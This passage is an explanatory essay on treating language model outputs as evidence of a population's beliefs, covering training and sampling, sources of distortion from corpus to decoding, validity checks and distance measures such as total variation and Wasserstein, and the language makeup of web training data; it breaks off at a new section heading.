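# Using language model outputs as evidence about a culture: sources of distortion, checks and corrections

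## What a language model's answer has to do with a culture

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words that are likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on trillions of words, most of which people wrote for one another, so some social scientists have begun to use the models to study people. They give a model a question from an opinion survey, a moral dilemma from a psychology experiment or a choice between two kinds of music, and treat the answers as evidence of what some population believes or likes. The answers cost little and arrive in minutes. They also seem to offer a way to study people who can't be interviewed, such as the dead.

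These researchers want to know a cultural distribution, which is the spread of beliefs, values, tastes or practices across a defined population. The target population is the people, place and time the researcher makes a claim about, such as adults in Brazil in 2026. A model generates its answer from patterns in text, so the answer depends on who wrote the text, what happened to that text before and during training, and how the researcher asked the question.

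### Next-word prediction, training and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. Older models calculated these probabilities by counting word sequences. Large models learn them by predicting the next word, as Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) explains. This first stage of training, called pretraining, repeats two steps trillions of times: the network predicts the next token of a passage from the corpus (the body of training text), and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

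The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss, which *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) defines over whole sentences. Token by token it amounts to:

loss = average of −log Q(next token, given the text before it)

The loss is lowest when Q, the model's probability, matches the real frequencies in the source of the text. If "agree" follows a certain opening more often than "disagree", a perfect predictor would give the two words probabilities in that same ratio, rather than putting all the probability on "agree". This property is much of the reason to hope that a model could represent a distribution of opinion and not just the majority view. However, the ratio is among texts that continue that opening, and it can differ from the ratio among people.

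A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. Given a survey question, it may answer or it may continue with a second survey question, since both happen in documents. Post-training, also known as alignment, turns a base model into an aligned model, the kind the public uses. Developers train it on example conversations and then on rewards or on human preferences between answers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) notes that tens of thousands of people rate model outputs for this purpose. Post-training makes a model helpful, and it can also change the opinions the model expresses.

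Probabilities still have to become words. The software can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the setting that controls the randomness, the temperature T. If s(w) is the network's raw score for token w, then

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / sum over all tokens w′ of exp(s(w′)/T)

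When the temperature T is 1, the program samples from the distribution the network learned. As T falls towards 0, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability, while a high T makes the tokens' probabilities more equal. A researcher who wants a distribution can read the token probabilities directly, if the developer makes them available, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

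### Seven stages between a population and an answer

Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees. Seven steps lie between those opinions and a model's answer, and any of them can change the proportions.

1. Some people write and most write little or nothing that lasts. If those who disagree are younger or more often online, they leave more text per head.
2. Writers choose their subjects. The 60% may think the statement too obvious to mention while the 40% argue against it at length, or the 40% may keep quiet because speaking up is risky. Novelists and reporters also put on the page opinions they do not hold.
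3. Developers collect some of this text and filter it.
4. The network learns some patterns in what remains better than others.
5. Post-training rewards some ways of answering and discourages others.
6. The researcher words the question, picks a language and a list of answer options, and perhaps adds a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated characteristics such as age, country and party.
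7. The software turns probabilities into one answer. Under greedy decoding, a model that had learned the split perfectly would say "agree" every single time.

The middle stages are secret for most commercial models. The Allen Institute for AI published them for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The team started with a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. To choose the mix, they sorted web pages into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different blends and fitted equations to predict which blend would give the best results on a set of test tasks. The chosen blend had a much larger share of pages about science, mathematics, technology and software. Within each topic, they then repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highly. In an illustrative curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped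 and the top 5% are used seven times. For a separate collection of academic PDFs, they kept only documents in English. After pretraining, they trained the models on a further 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, much of it machine-written, and then on long documents. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on examples and applied preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

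None of those steps was meant to change the balance of opinion on marriage or immigration. But the weight of an essay about marriage in Olmo 3's training data depends partly on whether pages on its topic improved tiny models' scores on unrelated tests, and on how a classifier rated its quality.

A match on one question therefore proves little. If a model agrees with the statement about 60% of the time, all seven stages may have preserved the proportion, or a post-training preference for agreeable answers may have offset an excess of dissenting text. On another question, those two errors could push the result in the same direction.

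### Why anyone expects text to carry a culture

The expectation that text can reveal something about a culture predates language models. *The Third Ambition* (Neuman and Coleman, 2026) traces it to the content analysis of the mid-twentieth century, when Harold Lasswell studied wartime propaganda as evidence of political intent and Bernard Berelson made the coding of texts a repeatable procedure. In the 1960s, Philip Stone's General Inquirer automated this work with dictionaries of psychological and moral categories. Google's Ngram Viewer later let anyone chart a word's use across centuries of books. All of these methods treat writing as a measurable trace of social life.

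Word embeddings brought in neural networks. An embedding gives each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts sit close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up near each other because both occur near "work" and "job", even if they never appear in the same sentence. Directions in the space also have meaning. Subtracting the position of "woman" from that of "man", doing the same with "she" and "he" and other such pairs, and averaging the results gives a line from feminine to masculine on which any other word has a place.

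Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, checked whether those places agree with what people think. They asked 398 American users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 59 items on scales from 0 to 100, such as how masculine a steak is, how upper-class opera is, or how strongly a first name suggests a white or a Black person. They weighted the answers by race, education and sex, then compared each item's average rating with its position in four embeddings, built from Google News, web pages, Wikipedia and Google's digitised books. The correlations were high for gender in all four embeddings, from 0.78 to 0.90, and lower for class, from 0.40 to 0.60. The correlations for race depended heavily on the source, with 0.70 for news, 0.49 for Wikipedia, 0.42 for web pages and 0.17 for books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the books,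 which include many technical reports, contain fewer everyday racial associations, and that converting all their text to lower case meant losing some of the word pairs that define the racial scale.

The embeddings were most accurate where the cultural distinction was clear. The news embedding correctly ordered by race every pair of first names for which the survey found a significant difference. For clothing, where respondents saw little racial difference, it was right 51.8% of the time, about chance.

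These associations reflect what people believe, which may differ from the facts. Music historians credit Black artists in Detroit with inventing techno, yet both the embedding and the survey respondents placed techno towards the white end. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) could measure this gap for occupations because the census records who holds which job. The gender lean of an occupation's name in a news embedding tracked women's actual share of the occupation fairly well (r² = 0.46). In a regression that included both the actual shares and crowdsourced stereotype ratings, only the ratings still predicted the lean. This is encouraging for a student of culture, who wants to measure shared beliefs.

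Kozlowski and colleagues compared words' positions in an embedding with respondents' average ratings. An embedding gives each word a single position, but respondents differed a good deal over the same item, by a standard deviation of about 21 points on the gender scale. Nothing in the word's position corresponds to that disagreement. So the best-known success of this line of work concerns which associations a population shares on average, and the correlations don't show how the population divides, such as whether it splits 60–40.

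Embeddings also had an advantage over today's models because researchers chose the texts and so knew whose associations they were measuring. As Nelson and Einhorn write in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, "The corpus was the perspective". An earlier study by Nelson used narratives from the nineteenth-century American South and found that Black women were closer than white women to the vocabulary of the economy and further from that of high culture. A current model blends languages, centuries and communities, so researchers can't attribute its output to a particular group without evidence that it corresponds to that group.

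### Neuman and Coleman: the model as a condensate

W. Russell Neuman and Chad Coleman, of New York University, make the fullest recent case for going ahead anyway. They write that artificial intelligence research has had two ambitions, to get work done and to keep capable systems safe and in line with human values. Their paper's title refers to a third, which is to use language models as scientific instruments for studying human behaviour, culture and moral reasoning.

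Their central distinction is between a model and its output. They call the model a "condensate", meaning a learned distribution of human symbolic behaviour. It is a structure of conditional probabilities that nobody can observe directly. Researchers see only generative output, a sample drawn from the condensate in response to a particular prompt. The output relates to the condensate roughly as interview answers relate to whatever produced them. Three cautions follow. Training is a mathematical procedure, so a different procedure applied to the same text could give a different condensate. The training text is a particular and unrepresentative selection. And because the model is a distribution, small changes to the prompt can change the output.

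On this account, the natural method is to compare responses across models and prompts. A response counts as a finding if models with different designs or training text all give it, or if it stays the same when the researcher varies the prompt. Agreement between models needs care, since Neuman and Coleman also think that most large models learn from very nearly the same text, which means the models are not fully independent sources.

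They compare the models with instruments that widened what a science could observe. The telescope showed astronomers things they had not been able to see and now had to account for, though it did not settle any dispute about the cosmos by itself. The Human Genome Project gave many disciplines a common body of data without explaining any biological function. The Large Hadron Collider cost physicists billions, and technology companies have now spent comparable sums on models that social scientists can use for almost nothing.

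The comparisons with a telescope and a genome database support the point that an instrument can be valuable without explaining anything, but they are weaker on what makes an instrument trustworthy. Astronomers know a telescope's optics and can test it on objects whose appearance they already know. A genome database keeps its records separate, so a biologist can go back to one stretch of DNA from one source. A model keeps no such records, as Neuman and Coleman acknowledge when discussing prompts that tell a model to draw only on, for example, its Hindi training text. Models give varied answers to such prompts, but the Hindi material is not stored separately inside the network, and the restriction is "inherently inferential and indirect".

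Neuman and Coleman refuse to treat model output as evidence about individual cognition, causes in human beings or prevalence, meaning how many people hold a view. According to their table of permitted inferences, answers given under persona prompts can be evidence of "discursive priors" (the range and distribution of responses that are culturally plausible according to the model), the stock of narratives and the range of norms, but not of population prevalence, demographic attitudes or opinion frequencies. In the example, a model might show that agreement and disagreement are both positions one can take in this culture, what reasons usually go with each, and which framings change the answer, but it would not establish the figure of 60. Underwood reached a similar conclusion from literary history in 2021. *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* argues that historians routinely find meaning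 that no single mind intended in genres and folktales, so a model need not resemble a mind to be worth studying, but scholars do need to know which practices it represents.

Their worked example is a study they call Six Llamas. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and made five variants by training small add-on components on the texts of Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. They gave all six models the same moral dilemmas and economic games. In the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give away, the Jewish and Islamic variants offered $100, the Christian and Buddhist ones $50, the unmodified model $40 and the Hindu one $25. Neuman and Coleman connect the two largest offers with traditions of obligatory charity, and say more broadly that the variants differ where scholars of religion would expect.

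This design is attractive because only the added text differs, but the evidence is thin. There are only six prompts, and the Christian texts run to about 52 million tokens against 5 million for the Islamic ones, so the amount of training varies along with the tradition. The paper also interprets its results generously. It counts the Prisoner's Dilemma as a case of convergence, though two of the six models chose to testify and four did not. With so few answers and such a large literature on religious ethics, a reader could find a doctrinal reason for almost any pattern.

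Neuman and Coleman do say what would undermine the method:

- repeated sampling fails to give reproducible patterns
- responses drift towards the generic or the institutionally sanitised whatever the prompt
- differences cannot be traced to identifiable features of the training text or the fine-tuning

The first test is easy to pass because a model at low temperature repeats its answers whether or not they resemble anyone's. The second is harder to pass. Nelson and Einhorn, reviewing attempts to simulate survey respondents, report that outputs cluster in a narrow range of positions even when researchers assign personas. The third is the most demanding, and outsiders cannot carry it out for most commercial models because the developers do not disclose the training text. It is feasible for a model like Olmo 3.

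The protection these conditions give a researcher depends on how she treats a mismatch with human data. Neuman and Coleman ask for agreement in direction or ordering, but not in size, and they treat discrepancies as a source of hypotheses "rather than as grounds for rejection". Under their rule, a systematic reversal counts against the method only if it lacks a theoretical explanation. Explanations are easy to find afterwards, so the rule works only if the researcher writes down beforehand which reversals would count against the method.

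### The model as lossy compression

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that makes files smaller by discarding detail. *Studying large language models as compression algorithms for human culture* (Buttrick, 2024) proposes using models to study the cultural distinctions in recorded communication, since they extract and reproduce the regularities of their training text. Farrell and colleagues group models with market prices and official statistics, which also reduce an enormous amount of detail to a usable summary from which the detail cannot be recovered.

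Compression has been more than a metaphor since Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured it. They write X for the text a model has seen, Y for the text that follows and Z for the network's internal representation. An ideal compressor makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

I stands for mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and β sets the weight of predictive power relative to brevity. The best Z keeps whatever in X helps to predict Y and drops the rest. In measurements taken during pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 first gained information about what comes next and then lost information about its input, moving close to the theoretical limit. Models from different developers compressed differently, probably because of their data and training recipes. The measurements mostly concern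 single tokens and very short sequences, so they don't show directly what happens to an opinion, but they do support the general rule that models keep the information that helps them predict.

JPEG compression follows a different rule. Engineers designed it around human eyesight, so that viewers would not notice what was removed. A language model keeps what helps it predict text, a criterion that was not chosen to suit sociological research. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations common in the training text and least accurate about rare ones. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* similarly finds that models learn frequent material first, and infrequent material only at larger scales. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by two of Farrell's group for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that training for good average performance makes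 models more accurate in common cases but less accurate in rare ones. This disadvantages small groups and people who appear little in the corpus, and the model's output may give no sign that a case is rare.

In the example, both sides of the 60–40 split are common among the people, but one side can still be rare in the text that the model compresses, and may be lost as a result. This risk is greater for a view that 3% hold, or for differences of opinion about the statement within a small religious minority.

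The compression view also offers the best argument for optimism about using model answers as evidence. Knowing something about a writer helps to predict what she will write next. A pamphlet that opens with a farmer's complaint about fuel taxes, for example, will probably not continue like a graduate student's blog. Training a network to predict text therefore encourages it to retain the links between kinds of people and the opinions they express. Persona prompts try to use those links, and Argyle and colleagues relied on them in 2023 when they proposed "silicon samples", sets of model answers that stand in for survey respondents. But the training rewards learning how farmers who publish tend to write, and a silicon sample has to reflect how opinions are divided among all farmers, including those who never publish.

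## Saying which distribution is meant and what would count as getting it right

Farmers who publish are a different population from farmers in general, and a model could describe one well and the other badly. A researcher therefore has to say which population a claim is about before asking the model anything. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, gives a basic rule for work on cultural material: a descriptive claim can be limited to the texts examined, but a claim about a wider population needs an explanation of how those texts relate to that population. Statistics can express the uncertainty in an estimate but can't fix a biased selection of sources.

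### One question, five claims

Surveys often ask how much people trust someone they meet for the first time. Suppose that in one country 55% answer "not at all", 20% "not very much", 15% "somewhat" and 10% "completely". A model prompted to answer as someone from that country is asked the question many times, and it gives these answers 88%, 6%, 4% and 2% of the time. Whether the model is right depends on what the researcher wants to know.

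If the claim is about published text, 88% may be a good estimate. Perhaps nine in ten of the country's stories, proverbs and advice columns that mention strangers recommend suspicion. The researcher still needs to say whether the figure is a percentage of passages, authors or copies sold, because these can differ.

A claim about the norms people voice could also be correct. Parents may tell their children never to trust a stranger, and nearly everyone, including many who trust strangers themselves, may repeat the advice when asked how a sensible person behaves. To check this, a researcher would need a survey question about what people should do, because the question about personal trust doesn't measure norms.

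The output is wrong by 33 percentage points as an estimate of how many people hold the view. But it ranks the four answers correctly, so "most people here don't trust strangers at all" is true, while "almost everyone feels that way" is false. Neuman and Coleman would not accept model output as evidence of prevalence in either case.

In a neighbouring country in the same example, 35% of people answer "not at all" and the model's figure is 68%. The model's figures for both countries are 33 points too high, but the 20-point difference between the countries is exactly right. This output would be useful for studying group differences but not for studying either country alone.

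The last kind of claim concerns the correlation structure, meaning how answers to different questions are related across people. Suppose half of a population trusts strangers and half trusts the courts, with 40% trusting both, 40% trusting neither and 20% trusting only one, which gives a correlation of 0.6. A model could reproduce both marginal distributions (the answer shares for each question taken by itself) and still make the answers independent, with 25% of its simulated people in each of the four combinations. The correlation would then be zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that trust in strangers is unrelated to trust in the courts.

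*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models' answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, on the two value scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised for comparing countries. The models were accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about change within countries over time.

Differences between groups need their own measure of success. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) regresses the differences between societies in a model's answers on the differences in survey answers. A slope of 1 means that the model recovers the surveyed differences in full, and a slope of 0 means that its differences are unrelated to them. With prompts in the local languages of 16 societies, four recent models had slopes from 0.38 to 0.57.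 For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. So a model's answers can be somewhat informative about differences across a broad set of societies but provide almost no information about the differences between a particular pair.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

For prevalence, the simplest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. In the trust example:

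½ × (|0.55 − 0.88| + |0.20 − 0.06| + |0.15 − 0.04| + |0.10 − 0.02|) = ½ × 0.66 = 0.33

A score of 0.33 means that 33 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the shares to match. Whether that is bad depends on the alternative. Someone who knew nothing about the country and guessed 25% for each answer would score ½ × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.30. The model's shares were in the right order but still scored worse than this uniform guess.

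Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations of human answers, built their score on that comparison:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from people ÷ distance of the uniform guess from people)

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The trust answers would score −10. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula fails for a question on which people split evenly. Of the 45 models they tested, the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The uniform guess is still a useful minimum, but a very low one. If last year's survey predicts this year's to within 0.05, a model with a distance of 0.20 adds nothing, however far it beats a uniform guess.

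The target population in these tests also needs checking, because only 8 of the 20 datasets come from representative samples, and the default group for a dataset can be as narrow as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A good score on such data shows that a model can imitate those participants.

Total variation distance treats every misplaced answer alike. Calling someone who trusts strangers "somewhat" a person who trusts them "completely" costs as much as calling her someone who trusts them "not at all". When answers have an order, the 1-Wasserstein distance takes it into account by multiplying the share of answers that must move by the number of steps they move. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose it for American opinion surveys for this reason. To turn the model's trust answers into the human ones, 14 points have to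 move one step, 11 points two steps and 8 points three steps:

(0.14 × 1) + (0.11 × 2) + (0.08 × 3) = 0.60

The same number comes from adding up the percentages for each set of answers from left to right and summing the gaps between the two sets of running totals. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to questions with ten-point scales. Here the running totals are 55, 75 and 90% for people and 88, 94 and 98% for the model. The gaps are 33, 19 and 8 points, which add up to 60 points, or 0.60. For the uniform guess, the gaps are 30, 25 and 15 points, which add up to 70 points, or 0.70.

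Measured by Wasserstein distance, the model does better than the uniform guess. The guess assigns 25% of the country to "completely", when the correct share is only 10%, and the Wasserstein distance penalises it for placing so many answers so far from where they should be. A researcher who wants to know how distrustful a country is has good reason to prefer this measure, while one who needs the share choosing each option should use total variation. She should choose before seeing the results, because here the choice determines whether the model passes.

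Wasserstein distance makes no sense for categories without an order, such as favourite kinds of music, because it would depend on how the options were numbered. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance alongside the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order and compares each set of shares with the average of the two. On the trust figures, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.32 for the model and 0.28 for the uniform guess, so the uniform guess is closer by this measure, as it is by total variation.

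Rescaling can make a weak result look strong. Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its maximum, subtract the result from 1 and call this alignment. The maximum distance for the trust answers is 3 steps, so the model's alignment is 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80, only slightly above the uniform guess's 0.77.

Many studies compare only averages, which can hide large differences in how answers are spread. Suppose people spread themselves evenly over a five-point scale, 20% on each point, while a model answers "3" every time. Both have a mean of 3, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 for the people and 0 for the model. Comparing only the means would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.80 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

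Chance also produces some distance. Even if a model had learned the trust shares perfectly, a sample of 100 answers would be about 0.06 away from them on average. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* resamples the human answers 1,000 times to get a confidence interval for each distance, but treats the model's 100 answers as fixed. The interval is reasonable for a claim about those 100 answers, but too narrow for a claim about what the model tends to answer.

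### Construct validity

All these measures use the human answers as the standard of correctness. But the researcher probably cares about trust, and the answers to one survey question capture it only partly. Some respondents may have thought of tourists and others of door-to-door salesmen. The degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture is called construct validity.

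In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers turn a loose concept into an explicit definition, build an instrument from that definition, and apply the instrument to get measurements. Each step involves choices, so researchers should question whether the instrument and its results are valid before relying on them. For simulated trust, the instrument includes the model, the persona prompt, the wording, the answer options and the method of counting.

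Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a measurement valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He discusses tests of what models can do, but the accounts apply equally to measurements of populations.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a measure's validity depends on whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. A measure of trust, for example, should rise and fall with willingness to lend or to join associations if a theory of trust connects them. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same answers can be valid for comparing two countries but invalid for describing one. Denny Borsboom required that the attribute exist and that changes in it cause changes in the measurement. This test is hard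 for a language model to pass, because if trust collapses after a scandal, the answers of a model trained before the scandal will not change. Even a newly trained model will reflect the collapse only as far as it shows in what people write and what developers keep in the training data.

On all of these accounts, a measurement must be consistent to be valid, but consistency alone isn't enough. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) adds the variation in a model's answers from random seeds to the variation from rewording the prompt, then divides the sum by the variation between models. When the ratio exceeds 1, noise is larger than the differences that researchers want to interpret as cultural. The study placed twelve models from four institutional origins on the Inglehart–Welzel map and found that validity fails substantially.

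A model could pass that test and still have the problem that Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, raises about models that label texts. A model that agrees with human coders is a reliable coder, but it may reach the right label through something that merely tends to accompany the concept. For instance, a model might rate countries' trust correctly because it associates trust with wealth. It would then be wrong about a poor country with high trust, which is probably the case a researcher would find interesting.

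Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, distinguish six kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table applies them to simulated answers about trust in strangers.

| Kind of validity | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Read a sample of answers and look at the overall shares |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same concept? | Compare them with a recent survey of the same population |
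| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory expects? | See whether simulated members of associations are more trusting |
| Predictive | Do they track outside facts they should relate to? | Compare regions with the rate at which people return lost wallets |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a neighbouring concept instead? | See whether the answers merely follow national income |
| Content | Do they cover every side of the concept? | Ask about strangers of another religion or nationality too |

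### How researchers define and validate their measurements

Desai and colleagues also examined 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in leading journals of political science, psychology and general social science. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to produce a number or category for a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks.

For 29 of the tasks, the researchers gave the concept as a single word or short phrase. In one prompt, researchers asked whether a post was offensive, to be answered with 1 or 0, but didn't define "offensive". Only 4 tasks had a prompt with a detailed definition that stated what to include and exclude. Human coders can rely on shared training or ask one another what a concept means, but a model relies on patterns in its training text, so the researcher has in effect left the definition to the model. Halterman and Keith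 found in 2025 that detailed definitions can make a model's labels less accurate. Desai and colleagues still recommend writing the definition down, because without one nobody can check whether the labels are right.

The papers reported no validation for 8 tasks. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind. By far the most common kind was convergent validation, which compares a measure with another measure of the same concept. Researchers used it for 39 tasks.

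Many of the comparisons were weak. For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another computer method, sometimes in addition to human labels. In 8 cases the other method was an off-the-shelf tool, and in 6 of those they had not shown that the tool worked on their material. Some researchers checked only a tiny part of the data, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. Many reported percentage agreement, which can make a model look better than it is. If 90% of posts are inoffensive, a program that labels every post inoffensive agrees with a perfect coder 90% of the time but never finds an offensive post.

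The audit is a limited guide to cultural simulation because in 47 of its 50 tasks the model annotated or coded existing data. Only 3 tasks, in two papers, involved simulated survey respondents. When a model miscodes a post, a second reader can find the mistake by rereading the post. A simulated respondent's answer has no such source, so checking it depends more on comparison with outside evidence. The audit's own coding also depended mainly on one person. Two coders described separate halves of the papers, then the primary coder reviewed the other's work and assigned the kinds of validity, with the rest of the team settling unclear cases. Another coder could get different counts for the rarely used kinds, but convergent checks would very likely still dominate.

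Convergent validation also depends on comparing the model with the right people. Karjus points out that a model may have to approximate a domain expert, a defined group of annotators or a whole distribution of perspectives, and that success at one does not count as success at another. If three experts agree that a joke is offensive, we still know little about how a country divides over it. When the target is the country's range of views, human disagreement is part of the result, and taking a majority vote before comparing would discard it.

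### Whether the instrument helps to make the culture it measures

In *Language Models as Measurement Apparatus for Culture*, Chang (2026) argues that the model, data, annotation and evaluation together form an apparatus that helps constitute the cultural reality it measures. Chang therefore rejects the picture used so far, in which trust in strangers is something out in the world that a survey or a model gets right or wrong. The argument draws on the theorist Karen Barad. An essay in Articulations explains that Barad criticises representationalism, her term for the belief that representations and the things they represent are independent of one another.

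Barad calls the boundary between a phenomenon and the instrument that measures it the "agential cut". The boundary is contingent, and Chang holds that researchers draw it through their design choices. With language models, the phenomenon and the instrument are also entangled from the start, because the models have already absorbed much of the culture they are supposed to measure.

*Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350,842 utterances from television. Female characters started conversations in proportion to their speaking time, but were 1.2 times as likely as male characters to be the person addressed or a side-participant. The researchers would have found no imbalance if they had tracked only who starts conversations, instead of also recording listeners and bystanders.

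In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 fill in missing names in passages from books to infer which books the models had memorised. The models did much better at other tasks on memorised books than on the rest. A scholar who used them to compare famous novels with obscure ones could mistake this gap in accuracy for a difference between the novels themselves.

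But *Speak, Memory* is also the best reply to a strong reading of Chang's argument. The team identified one way the instrument affected its results and measured the effect. Researchers can do the same for other parts of the apparatus by changing one at a time and recording what happens. In the television study, the best model's performance dropped substantially when the researchers hid the characters' identities. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) makes a similar claim on a larger scale, that culture and cognition shape each other "in a measurable way". Karjus accepts that models bring new sources of error but thinks measurements still support cultural claims by mostly the same logic.

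Chang would probably accept much of this reply, since the paper calls for an empirically rigorous programme and examines the apparatus itself, including how it erases cultural markers and how well it handles historical material. The remaining disagreement is over whether anything stays fixed while the instrument varies. Perhaps little does for a category such as "side-participant", but a good deal does for the trust question. The 55% is partly a product of the survey, and some people would have chosen a middle option if there had been one. But prompting a model doesn't change how trusting people in the country are, so a model's estimate of 88% for the same question is an ordinary error.

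Chang's claim becomes literally true if people start to learn their norms from models or use models to answer surveys. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* distinguishes AI as a mirror of culture from AI as an engine of it, and an engine changes the culture that the researcher is trying to measure. Karjus warns that material from crowdsourced surveys may already come from generative models, in which case the human benchmark used to check a model contains model output.

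## Finding out whose writing the model learned from

The public web is the largest source of training text, and developers get much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that has scanned the web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan. The archive includes only pages that someone has put online where the crawler can reach them, so it leaves out private messages, nearly all conversation and everyone who doesn't write.

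### Who writes, and how much

Language is the easiest to measure of the ways in which the archive differs from the world's population. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 35.9% of Common Crawl's text pages were in English only, 25.0% were in English and another language, and 37.3% had no English. Other estimates differ because they count different things. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English was the language of 49.5% of websites that month, but a count of sites gives a one-page site the same weight as an encyclopaedia. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. The Common Crawl figures matter most for a claim about a model, because developers start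 from the crawl.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) gives the International Telecommunication Union's estimate of each language's share of internet users, which is a useful intermediate figure.

| Language | Speakers | Internet users | Common Crawl pages |
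|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 25.9% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Arabic speakers are online at least in proportion to their numbers, so lack of internet access can't explain the Arabic figure. The crawl holds about twelve times as many pages per English-speaking internet user as per Arabic-speaking one. Some Arabic speakers may read without posting, write in English, or post inside apps that the crawler can't enter. The crawler also misses some web pages, which probably explains much of the shortfall in Chinese pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

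State media produce a substantial share of the text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus, and found that they made up 5.3% of the Arabic pages and between 5% and 18% of the pages in several small languages. The number of state media pages has little to do with a country's population. Serbia had 991,000 pages for 6.6 million people, while Belarus had 852,000 for 9 million.

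People who disagree can also differ in how much they write. In the population from the first section, 60% agree with a statement and 40% don't. Suppose each opponent writes three times as much as each supporter. For every 100 people, the supporters produce 60 units of text and the opponents produce 40 × 3 = 120, so 60 of the 180 units, or 33%, express agreement. A model that learned this text perfectly would present the majority view as a minority one.

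### What people don't bother to write

Writers leave out what their readers already know, a habit called reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme showed how large its effects are with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times, so anyone who treated word counts as counts of events would conclude that people murder more often than they exhale.

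Customs and beliefs have the same problem. A family that takes its shoes off at the door has no reason to write about it, but someone writing a guidebook for foreigners does.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested whether a larger corpus would fix this kind of omission in models that match images with captions. People rarely write where one object is relative to another, because readers rarely need to know. In one web-scale collection of captions, only about 0.1% described such a relation. Models did badly on questions about positions, counts, negation and the order of events, and larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages didn't solve the problem. Asking for the missing information did help. Annotators given different instructions mentioned positions and numbers two to three times as often for the same images. The experiment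 concerned pictures rather than opinions, but in both cases people leave out what readers don't need. A bigger crawl therefore probably won't supply a society's unspoken assumptions, though asking its members to write them down might.

### Text about a group by people outside it

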